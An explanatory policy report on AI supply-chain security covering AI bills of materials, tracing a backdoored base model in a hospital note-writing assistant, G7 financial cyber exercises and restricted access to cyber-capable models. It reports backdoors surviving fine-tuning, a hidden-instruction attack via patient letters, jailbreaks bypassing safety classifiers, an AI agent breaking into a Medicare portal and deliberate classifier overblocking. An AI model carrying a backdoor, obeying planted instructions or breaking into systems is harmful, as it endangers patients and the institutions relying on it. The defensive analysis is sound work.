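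1. The hospital's inventory program searches its records for Larch 8B. It finds two systems, WardNotes and a tool that sorts incoming post.
2. The program compares the hashes of the base models. The one for WardNotes matches the altered file. The one for the post tool matches the original that Larch Labs published, so this attack did not affect it.
3. Staff calculate the hash of the WardNotes model on the server and get 7c1e…, which confirms that the record describes the model in use.
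4. The hospital switches WardNotes off, and doctors write the summaries themselves. Staff keep the model file and the logs as evidence.
5. Staff search the notes for the trigger phrase. Doctors check the affected summaries, beginning with patients who are still in the hospital.
6. The vendor fine-tunes a clean copy of Larch 8B on the same notes, tests it, and sends version 2.4 with a new hash and a new record. The hospital checks the hash before switching the assistant back on.

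The hospital needed the lineage entry to trace its model to the backdoored one. Searching its servers for a file with the hash 91b0… would have found nothing, because fine-tuning had changed the weights and therefore the hash. The hospital also could not assume that fine-tuning had removed the backdoor, since backdoors can survive further training.

### When the entry is "unknown"

The search worked because the vendor had recorded the hash of the file it downloaded. Other entries would have told the hospital less:

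| Entry for the base model | What the hospital knows | Sensible response |
|---|---|---|
| Name and version, but no hash | It may have the altered copy | Restrict the assistant until the vendor has checked |
| "Unknown" | Any warning about any base model might apply | Ask the vendor to investigate, or look for another product |
| "Withheld" | The vendor has the answer | Demand a yes or no |

The G7 text tells authors to write "unknown" when they lack certain details, such as a version number or access to the model file. In July, CISA and its partners went further and asked authors to distinguish details they do not know from details they choose to withhold. Buyers may treat a record as incomplete if its author withholds essential data. The distinction is an improvement because a vendor that does not know its own base model has a different problem from one protecting a trade secret.

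Records of what public AI models are made of are often incomplete. *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness* (Erfan, Ryan and Rahman, 2026) used an automatic tool to generate records for 97,940 models on Hugging Face, all with more than 100 downloads. The tool also scored each record for completeness. The average score was 54 out of 100, and the highest was 69.

Even the score of 54 makes the records look better than they are, because every record earned 20 points for formal entries such as the version of the data format. Documentation of the models' training, limitations and evaluation averaged only 20% of the possible score. The records named a licence for 73% of the models and a dataset for 39%. Developers may know more than these records contain, because the tool could use only what they had published and may have missed some of that. Buyers who rely on public documentation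 are also limited to what developers publish.

*Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (2026) examined a wider set of 1.9 million Hugging Face models, including many that hardly anyone uses. Only 7.1% declared their training datasets in the platform's data fields, and 29.6% named a base model. Some of the others have no base model because their developers trained them from scratch, but the entry is blank whether a base model was omitted or never existed. Anyone searching for models built on a bad base model therefore cannot rule out those with a blank entry.

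Many developers of large commercial models treat training data and lineage as trade secrets, as Friedman and Leiserson (2026) point out in *Driving AI Transparency*, a memo for the US-based Institute for Security and Technology. The origin of the data will therefore often be missing for the most widely used models. Friedman and Leiserson would keep the field for it anyway and have vendors mark the information as missing, so that buyers can see this and press for it.

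### Records that go out of date

A record describes a system at one moment. CISA and its partners want a new record for every new version, which is manageable for a product like WardNotes that the hospital updates twice a year, but harder for an online service that its provider changes constantly. If the provider updates its model every week but sends a record every three months, the record is correct for one week in 13.

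CISA and its partners acknowledge that so many records could overwhelm both the provider and the customer. They suggest that customers fetch a current snapshot through an automatic connection when they need one. The provider would also have to keep old records so that, after an incident, the hospital could find out which model wrote last month's summaries.

Step 3 of the WardNotes example would also fail for an online service, because the hospital needed the model file to calculate the hash. A customer that uses a model over the internet does not have the file, so it must trust that the provider runs the model it has listed.

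### The same parts with different powers

Even an accurate, current record leaves out much of what happens while a system runs. Suppose a patient's notes contain a letter with a hidden instruction, and WardNotes follows it. No component has changed, so the record stays the same and every hash still matches. The G7 list covers some of the conditions for such an attack. Data flow includes connections to outside services, and security controls can include protection against hidden instructions. The hospital needs its logs to find out what the assistant read and did.

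Radanliev (2026), in *Execution-bound advisory automation for agentic AI*, argues that a static list of components cannot show whether attackers can exploit a flaw in an AI agent. He proposes combining the list with data recorded while the agent runs, and generating security notices from both. The evaluation used about 10,000 component entries in artificial workloads, so it is evidence that the method can process such data, but not that it works in a hospital.

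A list of ingredients also doesn't show how much a system is allowed to do on its own. Two versions of WardNotes could have the same model, data and software, but one might only draft summaries for a doctor to read, while the hospital allows the other to order medication as well. The altered Larch model would be far more dangerous in the second version, but the two lists would be nearly identical.

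The working group considered adding an element for a system's level of autonomy, which it recognised would help in assessing the damage from a compromised system. It decided not to list autonomy separately and noted that jurisdictions may address it in different ways, including through safety requirements. The law firm Morgan Lewis, in *US CISA, G7 Partners in Europe and Asia Release Minimum Elements* (2026), considers this a point to watch as companies deploy more agents.

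Researchers have proposed ways to fill the gap. *AgentRiskBOM* (2026) describes a record of the authority an organisation gives an agent. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) outlines an "Agent Bill of Materials" that would include each connected tool's hash, permissions and last audit date. A file manager, for example, might have permission to read one folder and write to another. The survey presents the bill of materials as a concept, without a standard or working software.

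Adding a field would not guarantee that anyone filled it in. The tool that Erfan and colleagues used already has a field for autonomy, but it was empty in all 97,940 records, partly because a model on a download site has no permissions until somebody builds a system around it. The hospital grants those permissions, so it can record them in its own inventory without waiting for the G7. Leaving autonomy out does more harm when a buyer wants to compare products before installing them.

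### Minimum elements or possible ones

In CyberScoop's *Major world economies spell out key elements of AI 'ingredients list'*, three specialists welcomed the list, but each had a different complaint.

Allan Friedman, who promoted SBOMs in two US government agencies and co-wrote the institute's memo, thinks the document's title is wrong. He regards its elements as potential rather than minimum ones because they are not mandatory. Put this way, the objection is not entirely convincing. The general SBOM list creates no new requirements either, and a voluntary list can still define what a record must contain to count as an SBOM.

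In their memo, Friedman and Leiserson call elements such as "security controls" open-ended at best. One vendor could fill in that element with "encryption and access controls" and another with a 40-page attachment. A program could not compare the two entries, and a buyer could not reject the shorter one as incomplete. Hashes and version numbers don't have this problem. The G7 list mixes both kinds of element without indicating which ones a vendor should complete first.

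Daniel Bardenstein, chief executive of Manifest Cyber, was concerned that organisations might find the guidance hard to put into practice. The Hugging Face results support this concern, at least for open models. A small vendor can calculate a hash in minutes but may have no way to find out how the developer of its base model cleaned the training data.

Dmitry Raidman, chief technology officer of Cybeats, estimated that the list covers 80% to 90% of what is needed but said it does not deal adequately with runtime. Bardenstein and Raidman have built tools that generate such records, so they have an interest in wider use of the records and perhaps in rules that make the tools harder to do without. Their criticisms are still plausible, but neither is a reason to abandon the list.

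The working group had already conceded part of Raidman's point, writing that an SBOM for AI "by itself is not sufficient" to increase security along the supply chain and that organisations have to connect it to vulnerability scanners and security notices. The WardNotes record, for example, became useful only when the warning arrived and the hospital had a program to compare it with the record. By November, Friedman was similarly arguing on a podcast that knowing what is inside software is only the beginning (Schleifer, 2026, *Software Transparency Is Changing*).

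### Who is adopting it

Formats and tools for producing records existed before the G7 list. SPDX and CycloneDX, the two widely used SBOM formats, can already describe models and datasets. Friedman and Leiserson report that several companies sell tools for creating AI records and that at least two open-source projects develop them. They also know of more than one major contractor that claims to keep such records internally, possibly in anticipation of government requirements. *G7 SBOM for AI* (2026), a small open project, has begun turning the 50 elements into a machine-readable vocabulary, though it is still at version 0.1.0.

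This is better evidence of supply than of use. It does not show how many hospitals have asked for a record that follows the G7 list, or whether anyone has used one to trace a bad model. Outsiders also cannot easily check a contractor's claim about its internal records.

The history of ordinary SBOMs suggests that adoption could spread through rules set by other bodies. By June 2026, a tracker run by Raidman's company listed 88 standards and regulations related to SBOMs. Since March 2023, American law has required makers of internet-connected medical devices to submit an SBOM when they apply for approval, and Morgan Lewis notes that the regulator may refuse an application with a deficient SBOM. The law covers software components, so it does not require the G7's entries on models and datasets. Morgan Lewis nevertheless expects contracts to request AI records more often, and thinks the records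 could help companies prepare the documentation that the EU's AI Act requires.

American policy has also moved toward lighter reporting requirements. In January 2026 the White House budget office withdrew its requirement for software suppliers to attest to their security practices, and left agencies to judge the risks themselves. An earlier rule on connected cars would have required companies to file an SBOM or a hardware list every year. After companies objected that the information was sensitive, the Commerce Department let them keep supporting documents and provide them on request.

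### Creating supply and demand

Friedman and Leiserson's proposals address a deadlock in which vendors hesitate to produce records while customers ask for different things, and customers cannot ask for the same thing until someone defines it.

On the supply side, their draft legislation proposes a shorter list of 21 fields to consider, 12 for datasets and nine for models, on top of a full SBOM. Both have a lineage field, and datasets also have one for a version or date. The responsible official would have 540 days to settle the list with companies, researchers and other users, and the government would then have 180 days to change its purchasing rules. The two periods total almost two years, which is a long time in AI, though the G7's list took about a year from the first vision and created no obligations.

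Even the shorter list includes fields that are hard to fill in. Friedman and Leiserson admit that a dataset's country of origin is hard to determine when the data was collected from many countries, and that nobody has properly defined how to record a dataset's processing history.

Buyers could begin at once, because their part does not depend on an agreed list. A government or hospital would require its vendors to keep an inventory of every model, dataset, program and service in their products. Vendors would not have to hand the inventory over, but they would have to use it to assess new warnings promptly and to answer questions about particular components or suppliers. The payment card industry already requires companies to keep a simple inventory of the outside software in their own programs.

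The weakness is that the customer has to trust the vendor. A vendor with a poor inventory could sign the contract and hope that no warning arrives. Friedman and Leiserson suggest that laws against false claims and checks by outside certifiers would reduce this risk. They also warn that if customers demand full records before anyone has agreed on the contents, each customer will end up with its own version, which would raise costs and turn vendors against the idea. They therefore want both sides to advance together, with an independent civil society organisation running the process. The institute is a nonprofit of that kind, so it might benefit from its own recommendation.

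The draft contract asks for an inventory that allows a "timely assessment" of new risks but does not define "timely". A hospital could set a deadline, such as one working day, and test the vendor before an emergency by naming a base model, asking which of the vendor's products contain it, and timing the answer.

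## Rehearsing an AI-driven attack on the financial system

An attack on a large bank could require several governments to make decisions on the same morning, so financial authorities need to practice reaching each other and can time how quickly they do it. The Cyber Expert Group has run cross-border exercises for several years, and in October 2026 Japan's finance minister said that the G7 had approved new ones on frontier AI.

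### How a cyberattack spreads between banks

Finance has good reason for its own G7 track, since trouble at one bank can reach others before anyone knows the cause. It spreads fastest through payments. Banks send each other money across borders within seconds, and each relies on incoming payments to fund its outgoing ones. Suppose Bank B has €100 million in cash, expects €300 million from Bank A today and owes Bank C €250 million. If an attack stops A from paying, B is €150 million short, even though B itself was not attacked. Unless B can borrow the difference, C will be short too.

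Banks also share cloud providers, software and increasingly AI models, so the same flaw may exist in many of them.

Doubt can spread without any technical connection. A bank lends out most of its deposits and keeps only part as ready money. If it has €100 billion in deposits and can pay out €20 billion at short notice, it can survive withdrawals of €2 billion a day for ten days. If frightened customers use banking apps to withdraw €20 billion in a day, its ready money runs out that day.

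The most dangerous attack of this kind corrupts a bank's records. Customers can wait for a website to come back, but if an intruder has altered account balances, the bank may not be able to prove who owns what. A central bank can lend to a bank that is short of cash, but it cannot repair the bank's records. Customers of other banks with the same software then have a reason to withdraw their money first.

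An outage alone seldom starts a bank run. The CrowdStrike failure of 2024 disrupted many large American banks, but no run followed. The cause was public within hours, and nobody had reason to think account balances were wrong.

### The expert group's statement on AI

The G7 Cyber Expert Group's September 2025 statement covered deepfake scams, automated exploits and poisoned data. It also warned that weak human oversight could delay the detection of an incident, and that firms without AI expertise may be especially vulnerable. A serious incident at a widely used AI provider could affect many financial institutions. The damage would depend on how critical the service was and whether they could replace it.

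The group suggests seven questions for firms. They are sensible but hard to score, so the right-hand column below adds a figure for each that would make two banks' answers comparable.

| Subject | Question for the firm | A figure that would help |
|---|---|---|
| Governance | Do the firm's oversight arrangements respond to new AI risks? | Days between a new warning and a decision by management |
| Design | Do its AI systems follow secure-by-design principles? | Share of systems with an outside security test |
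| Data | Does it vet its data sources and track where data came from? | Share of systems with a complete record |
| Logging | Does it log and review anomalies? | Hours from an anomaly to its review |
| Identity | Can its systems withstand impersonation and AI-enabled fraud? | Share of test calls with cloned voices that staff accept |
| Incident response | Do its plans cover AI-enhanced attacks and AI-specific incidents? | Hours to restore payments from clean copies |
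| Skills | How will it get enough expertise? | Number of trained staff on call at night |

The suggestions for authorities are to build up their own expertise, encourage firms' leaders to take responsibility, keep in touch with technology companies and researchers, and add AI to their existing risk procedures.

The group writes that the statement "does not set guidance or regulatory expectations", so a bank that answers "no" to all seven questions does not break any rule.

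Swedish evidence suggests that binding rules are not enough without inspections. Colliander (2026), in *AI-attacker mot banker ökar*, reports that Sweden's financial supervisor examined 50 banks, insurers, payment firms and trading platforms. In May 2026 it concluded that many Swedish financial firms did not meet the EU's digital resilience rules. The weaknesses included their continuity, crisis and recovery plans, which a bank would need in the first hours of an attack. Sweden is outside the G7, but the same rules bind banks in France, Germany and Italy.

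### The warnings of 2026

The expert group described AI as the latest in a series of innovations. Financial authorities became more worried in 2026, as AI models got better at finding and exploiting flaws. In July the European Systemic Risk Board, which monitors risks to the EU's financial system as a whole, issued a formal warning that advanced models could make cyberattacks faster, broader and more sophisticated.

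In the *FSB Chair’s letter to G20 Finance Ministers and Central Bank Governors* of 31 August, Bailey (2026), who chairs the Financial Stability Board, cautioned about frontier AI and warned that markets remained vulnerable to a disorderly correction, a sudden and chaotic fall in prices. There is a good case for considering the two dangers together. Banks that have just lost money on falling prices have less left to absorb the losses from a cyberattack, and nervous customers are more likely to take an outage as a sign of something worse.

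Colliander reports that the International Monetary Fund (IMF) also warned in October that better AI raises the risk of successful attacks on critical financial institutions or on market infrastructure, meaning the payment systems, exchanges and clearing houses that banks share. In more than 70% of cases in 2026, software makers barely had time to close a vulnerability before attackers used it, up 20 percentage points from the year before. The Business Index's *G7 Will Rehearse AI Attacks on Banks After IMF Warns* (2026) reports that the IMF is also concerned that an AI-enabled attack could damage market confidence as well as balance sheets.

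The 70% figure supports the IMF's claim about speed but does not show how much AI contributed. It is also a share of cases, so it could rise even if the number of attacks stayed the same.

Recent attacks on South Korean banks, including Shinhan and KB Kookmin, are a more direct warning. The hackers, who reportedly used advanced AI tools, exposed the personal data of at least 140,000 people. The stolen data can lead to fraud for years, but the attacks breached confidentiality and left account balances correct, so they are weak evidence for the wider loss of confidence that the IMF fears.

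Sarah Breeden, deputy governor of the Bank of England, said in October that banks could no longer assume their defences would withstand AI-driven attacks. To prepare for such attacks, the central bank is working with them on "bare metal" recovery, in which a bank rebuilds its systems on empty machines from copies it knows to be clean.

### How a cross-border exercise works

A recovery plan that nobody has practised may contain old telephone numbers or assume that someone else will make the hard decision. Exercises are a cheap way to find out. The G7's *G-7 Fundamental Elements of Cyber Exercise Programmes* (2020) describes how to run one, and a tabletop version for financial authorities could work as follows:

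1. **Set an objective.** Planners start from a risk assessment and choose something measurable. For example, all seven central banks should have the same facts within two hours.
2. **Write the scenario.** They use intelligence about real attackers and invite lawyers, press officers, police and important suppliers as well as technical staff. If they notice a gap in the real procedures, they can report it to the people responsible or leave it for the participants to discover. They should not quietly fix it, because the other participants would then never learn about it.
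3. **Present the first facts.** A facilitator describes the situation and asks each authority what it would do.
4. **Add new information at set times.** At 10:40, say, a newspaper names one of the banks. Planners call such events injects, and keep some in reserve in case the discussion drifts away from the objective.
5. **Decide and communicate.** Each authority chooses its action and tells the others. Assessors record whether it judged the problem correctly, followed its own procedures, chose something effective, and knew what the others were doing and why.
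6. **Review.** Participants give their first impressions immediately afterwards. A written report then lists the corrections, with a person responsible and a target date for each. A later exercise can test whether the corrections worked.

Planners should label every message clearly as part of an exercise. Otherwise, an invented report of a failing bank could leak and start a real run.

A tabletop exercise consists only of discussion. In a functional exercise, staff carry out their emergency tasks, such as alerting colleagues or setting up equipment, in a simulated environment. A full-scale exercise involves staff at every level. It costs much more, so organisations hold it less often.

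### The exercises of 2024 and 2026

The G7 has published few details of its two most recent exercises.

| | 2024 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Date | 17 April | Concluded on 18 May |
| Scenario | A large-scale attack on market infrastructure and financial firms in all G7 jurisdictions | A large-scale attack across all G7 jurisdictions |
| Participants | 23 financial authorities and private firms | Finance ministries, central banks, bank supervisors and market authorities |
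| Published lessons | None in detail | None in detail |

The 2024 date comes from Counter Terror Business' *G7 Cyber Expert Group carries out cross-border coordination exercise*, and the number of authorities comes from the Banque de France. The 2024 exercise built on earlier simulations and workshops on incident response, recovery and crisis communication.

The G7 Cyber Expert Group's announcement of the later exercise, *G7 2026 Cross Border Coordination Exercise (CBCE)* (2026), states that its sessions tested improvements from the previous rounds, as an exercise programme should. However, the group does not name the improvements or report whether they worked, so outsiders cannot tell whether the authorities performed better than in 2024. It also does not describe the simulated attack as AI-driven.

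The most useful result may be the group's long-term strategy to make exercises more frequent and consistent. Twenty-five months passed between the two exercises, long enough for many participants to change jobs and for AI models to become far more capable. The US Treasury, which co-chairs the group, expects to deepen this cooperation during the American presidency in 2027, so the programme has a good chance of continuing after the chair changes.

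### What the ministers agreed in Bangkok

Japan pressed for more work on AI throughout 2026. *Japan’s bank regulator sets up forum to counter Mythos-powered cyber threats* (Okasaka, 2026) reported in May that the country was bringing together 36 entities, including its largest banks, internet banks and the central bank, to develop a shared understanding of the threat from AI. The finance minister, Satsuki Katayama, then raised the subject with the rest of the G7, whose leaders had asked the Cyber Expert Group in June to improve information sharing.

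G7 finance ministers and central bank governors met in Bangkok on 15 October. According to Colliander, who cites Reuters, Katayama told journalists that the ministers' deputies had discussed tabletop exercises on the most advanced AI models and the ministers had now approved them. Officials would simulate AI-driven attacks, test how financial authorities respond and use the results to revise their crisis manuals. Private banks might join, depending on the scenario. Sellers (2026) also reports the approval in *G7 to war-game AI cyberattacks on banks as regulators sound systemic alarm*.

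The French presidency was more cautious. Il Sole 24 Ore Radiocor's *G7: comunicato, discussioni su rischi AI per settore finanziario* (2026) quotes a passage of the presidency's communiqué saying that ministers "discussed" the effect of frontier models on cyber risks in finance and ways to strengthen collective preparedness. The news agency treated this as only partial confirmation of earlier press reports about exercises. Katayama's account is specific and credible, but it describes a plan for which the G7 has not published any terms.

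Reports also differ on the purpose of the exercises. Radiocor says they would assess how dangerous frontier AI agents are, whereas the Japanese official Reuters quoted described a test of the authorities' response. A tabletop exercise suits only the second purpose, because officials cannot measure what a model can do by discussing a scenario. Institutes such as Britain's AISI already have better methods for that.

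No exercise in the new series is publicly known to have taken place. EconoTimes reported on 17 October that officials had not announced a date. But the G7's silence is weak evidence that none has been held, because the Bank of Canada's *G7 2026 Cross-Border Coordination Exercise (CBCE)* (2026) appeared on 31 July, 74 days after the May exercise ended. With a similar delay, the authorities could hold the first AI exercise in November and announce it in the new year.

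### One flaw in six banks

A suitable scenario for the new series would start with a flaw that several banks discover at the same time. This is more plausible than it used to be, because banks that search the same software with similar AI models are likely to find the same flaws. Attackers using similar models are likely to find them too.

Suppose six banks, in Milan, Paris, Frankfurt, London, Toronto and Tokyo, use an invented payment program called Larkgate, whose maker is in New York. At 09:00 Milan time on a Tuesday, an AI search at the Milan bank finds a flaw that would let an intruder redirect a payment before it goes out. By 09:40 the other five banks have found the same flaw. There is no patch, and it is the middle of the night in Toronto and New York.

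| Period | Who needs to know | What they need to know | What they have to decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| First hour | The six banks, their supervisors and Larkgate's maker | The affected version, what the flaw allows, and whether anyone has found an altered payment | Whether to keep paying, check payments by hand or disconnect |
| First day | Central banks, finance ministries, cybersecurity agencies and Larkgate's other users | Which banks cannot pay, how much money they are short, and when a patch will be ready | Emergency loans, the order of repairs and a joint public statement |
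| First week | Customers, investors, police and banks that cut their connections | Which payments went astray, who will compensate the victims, and whether the repaired systems are clean | When to reconnect, and what to publish |

The first decision depends on one fact. Suppose the six banks together send €1.2 billion an hour through Larkgate. Officials estimate a 10% chance that an attacker is already inside and would divert 1% of the money. The expected loss from continuing for an hour is:

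0.10 × 0.01 × €1.2 billion = €1.2 million

Disconnecting would hold up €1.2 billion in real payments every hour, so staying connected seems reasonable. Then the Frankfurt bank finds a diverted payment. If officials now put the chance of an attacker inside the six banks at 80%, the expected loss is €9.6 million an hour, eight times as much. The calculation leaves out the loss of confidence, which could cost far more than the stolen money.

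The other five banks therefore need to learn within minutes what the Frankfurt bank has discovered. But the Frankfurt bank has reasons to wait before telling them. The payment might be an ordinary mistake, and a rumour that intruders are inside the bank could lead customers to withdraw their money.

The G7 Cyber Expert Group's *G7 Fundamental Elements of Collective Cyber Incident Response and Recovery* (2025) recommends agreeing in advance on what triggers joint action, keeping contact lists up to date and allowing members to share information anonymously where appropriate. In this scenario, having the wrong night-time phone number for Larkgate's maker could do more harm than any disagreement between governments.

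### Where supervisors' duties conflict

Even with perfect contact lists, the authorities' duties would conflict. A bank supervisor has to find out what went wrong and may later punish the bank for it, but in the first hour the supervisor also needs the bank to speak freely. The expert group suggests separating the public sector's roles as supervisor and coordinator. One way is to give the coordinating role to an official who takes no part in enforcement. That would help only if the bank trusted the official not to pass on what it said.

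If the Frankfurt bank is listed on a stock exchange, a market authority may want it to tell investors important news promptly. The bank supervisor may prefer to wait for a patch, because an early announcement would tell attackers where to look and might frighten depositors. Under the expert group's suggestions, members could agree to inform each other before they publish a statement and not to comment on other members without their consent. This would prevent surprises, but it would not settle whether the duty to inform investors takes priority over the duty to protect the bank.

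Countries' interests could also conflict. Suppose Larkgate's maker has enough engineers to help two banks at a time. Each of the six supervisors has a duty to its own financial system, so each will want its own bank helped first. In Adnkronos' *Japan’s Katayama Says G7 to Discuss AI Defense Standards* (2026), Katayama says that banks cannot tackle every vulnerability and need to decide the order of repairs beforehand. She says protection against deposit outflows and money laundering, for example, should come first, and in July she expected the G7 to discuss criteria. Criteria for ordering repairs inside one bank would not settle whether a bank in Paris or one in Tokyo gets help first. An exercise could force officials to make that choice while nothing is at stake.

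A finance ministry might consider a bank holiday, an official closure that stops withdrawals for a day or two. The expert group lists it among the actions to prepare. A closure gains time for repairs, but it also makes clear that the problem is serious, and customers in neighbouring countries may then rush to withdraw money from their own banks. The ministry should at least warn the other six G7 governments before it acts.

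By the end of the week, the repaired banks want to reconnect, and every institution that cut them off wants proof that their systems are clean. If each of the six banks has 50 such partners and every partner runs its own check, that makes 300 checks, compared with six if the partners accept one shared assessment per bank. The G7 Cyber Expert Group (2025) published guidance in July to help countries and institutions develop rules for this step, but countries can adapt it as they like. Agreeing before a crisis on what proof is acceptable would probably save more time than any improvement in the checks.

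### What a rehearsal can reveal

An exercise on the Larkgate scenario would be good at exposing organisational failures. Participants could discover that nobody in Toronto answers the emergency number, that two central banks would publish contradictory statements, or that a supervisor has no legal power to share what a bank has told it. Officials can correct all of these problems cheaply. Participants would also get to know each other, which would make it easier to call someone in another country at night with incomplete information.

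A tabletop exercise does not test technical recovery. A bank can announce that it will restore its payment system in six hours, and nobody checks. Only an operational test, in which the bank restores the system from real backups onto empty machines, would show whether it takes six hours or six days. Depositors do not take part either, so planners have to assume how they would behave. Officials may also find it much easier to disconnect a bank when they know the money is imaginary.

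AI also makes it harder to time an exercise realistically. In the 2025 espionage campaign, Claude made several requests per second, while a facilitator gives participants perhaps 20 minutes to discuss each new fact. Unless the planners let the attack continue during these discussions, the exercise will make human coordination look faster than it is. Planners should also invite AI developers, which do not belong to any of the financial authorities' usual groups. A developer may be the only party able to see that an attacker is using its model and to block the account.

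Planners could also test how participants handle late or badly delivered information, since OpenAI's warning about the Medicare portal was both. An exercise in which every message reaches the right person immediately would not test for that failure.

The authorities have a good reason to keep detailed results secret, because a list of their weaknesses would help attackers. But they publish so little that legislators and bank customers cannot judge whether the exercises improve anything. The G7's guide already calls for measurable corrections with target dates. The Cyber Expert Group could publish how many corrections the last exercise produced and how many the members completed on time, without revealing what they were.

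## Deciding who may use the most capable models

The six banks in the Larkgate scenario found the same flaw because each could search its software with a capable AI model. Real banks cannot count on having access to one. In *G7 leaders discuss ‘trusted partners’ access for cutting-edge US AI models*, Rose, Rinke and Payne (2026) reported for Reuters on 16 June that no European bank had access to Anthropic's Mythos. Anthropic had been choosing the model's users since April, and the US government had intervened on 12 June.

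### Why wide and narrow access are both risky

A bank that wants to patch its payment program and a thief who wants to rob the bank can both ask an AI model to find weaknesses in the program's code. The answer is equally useful to each. The model's developer cannot tell them apart by the request alone, so it has to check who is asking or refuse everyone.

Every additional user is another opportunity for misuse. Suppose each organisation with access has a 0.1% chance per year that a criminal takes over one of its accounts and uses the model, and that these events are independent.

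| Organisations with access | Chance of at least one hijacked account in a year |
|---|---|
| 50 | 4.9% |
| 200 | 18% |
| 10,000 | Over 99.99% |

A hijacked account does less lasting harm than stolen weights because the developer can close the account. But a scheme with 10,000 members will not prevent all misuse, so it has to detect misuse quickly.

Limiting the most capable models to a few users leaves everyone else unable to search their own software for vulnerabilities with them. Anthropic writes in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) that it expects hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and software maintainers to need the most advanced cyber tools, which is more than an invitation-only programme is likely to reach.

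### Four ways to release a model

| Option | What speaks for it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| General release with safeguards | Reaches small hospitals and volunteer programmers whom nobody would think to invite | Safeguards block some honest work, and attackers may get round them |
| Selected defenders first | Gives makers of widely used software time to patch before attackers have an equal model | Somebody has to choose, and those left out stay exposed |
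| Allied governments | Lets each government judge the threat and warn its own operators | Governments own little of the software, and could use the model for spying |
| No release | Fewest people can misuse the model | Defenders get no help, and the developer's own use can still cause harm |

Giving defenders access first makes sense only if it gives them a head start. On 2 June Anthropic expected many other companies to have models like Mythos within six to 12 months. The lead was much shorter on one test. AISI reported in May that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had also taken over its simulated company network. The defenders' advantage therefore depends on how much they patch in the first few months.

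Withholding a model does not remove the danger either. The OpenAI agent that broke into the Medicare portal was an internal one.

General release depends on the safeguards. Anthropic's main safeguards are classifiers, smaller AI systems that monitor conversations and block harmful requests. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company deliberately sets them to block some requests that are probably harmless. An attacker who slightly fools a classifier is then more likely to get only something harmless that would have been blocked as a precaution. This precaution also means that programmers with legitimate purposes have some requests refused.

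### Project Glasswing and the June orders

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and said it did not plan to make it generally available. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) lists 11 outside partners, including Apple, Google, JPMorganChase, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations got access so they could scan the software they build or maintain. The model had already found thousands of serious flaws. One had been in the operating system OpenBSD for 27 years, and another was in a line of the video program FFmpeg that automated tests had reached five million times.

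By early June the first partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity, and checking and patching them had become slower than finding them. If each report took two hours to check, 10,000 reports would take about 12 people a year, not counting the time to write patches. On 2 June Anthropic extended the project to about 150 more organisations in more than 15 countries, including some in power, water and health care. Each had to meet security requirements before it could use the model.

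President Trump signed an executive order on AI the same day. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* told officials to design a voluntary procedure for new models within 60 days:

1. The director of the NSA decides, on the basis of classified tests, whether a model's hacking abilities make it a "covered frontier model".
2. The developer gives the government access for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get it.
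3. The developer and the government choose those partners together.

The relevant section of the order states that it does not authorise compulsory licensing of new models, but ten days later the government used export controls to restrict two models.

Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. Both are the same underlying model, but Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to selected Glasswing partners. At 5:21 p.m. Washington time on 12 June, Anthropic received a directive to suspend access for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. It could not reliably check users' nationality right away, so it closed both models to everyone, as Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) announced that day. A US official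 confirmed that the directive came from the Commerce Department, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026).

### Whether the ban was justified

Anthropic said the letter gave no details of the security concern. The company later traced the directive to a report by Amazon researchers, who had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and used it to identify several software flaws. In one case the model also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw. When Anthropic repeated the work with other models, several weaker ones found the same flaws, and every model it tested could write the same exploit code, including Kimi K2.7, an open-weight Chinese model.

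If those tests are right, closing Fable 5 took almost nothing away from attackers. But Anthropic ran the tests itself, and they address only one of the reported concerns. According to Engadget's *Anthropic gets US government's permission to redeploy its Mythos cybersecurity AI model*, US authorities also worried that a group linked to China had gained access to Mythos 5. That would have been far more serious because Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, but no public evidence shows whether it happened.

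The dispute was hard to resolve partly because nobody had agreed how serious a "jailbreak", a way round a model's safeguards, has to be before a government should act. Anthropic has since proposed scoring jailbreaks on four points: how much ability the attacker gains beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack the method works for, how easily someone can turn it into an attack, and how easily others can find it. By Anthropic's account, the Amazon method would score low on the first two. It might score high on ease, since it essentially asked the model to read some code and fix the flaws. With a common scale, the two sides would have known which point they disagreed about, though they would still have disagreed.

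### When access returned

| Date in 2026 | Fable 5 | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 9 June | Public | Selected Glasswing partners |
| 12 June | Closed to all customers | Closed to all customers |
| 26 June | Still closed | US organisations that the government has approved |
| 30 June | Export controls lifted | Export controls lifted |
| 1 July | Public again, worldwide | Approved US organisations; talks continue about other partners |

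On 26 June, the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, partially reopened access to Mythos 5 with a letter allowing its use by "certain trusted partners" (Wingrove and Metz, 2026, *Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use*). *US allows partial release of Anthropic's Mythos AI model* (Fatimah, 2026) puts their number at more than 100 US companies and institutions. The approved companies could let their foreign staff use the model without an export licence. The original order had barred such staff, such as a German engineer at an American power company, though it would not have stopped an American criminal from using the model.

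To restore access to Fable 5, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the Amazon method in over 99% of cases but also interrupts ordinary programming work more often. The company promised the government earlier access to powerful models, quick notice of serious jailbreaks and computing power for joint research. The Commerce Department can withdraw access again whenever it sees fit (Axios, *Trump puts allies on notice*, 2026).

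### What became of the trusted-partner scheme

At the Evian summit, delegates discussed the scheme mainly with Lutnick. It would have exempted trusted partners, which could be countries or companies, from the ban on foreign users, but the exemption became unnecessary once the ban was lifted. The G7 has not published a list of trusted countries or rules for joining one. At the end of the summit, the French president described a wider plan for a platform on which democracies would agree on common standards for frontier models, with ministers finalising the work in September (Macron, 2026, *Press conference by M. Emmanuel Macron, President of the Republic*). The digital ministers' October statement still discussed only options.

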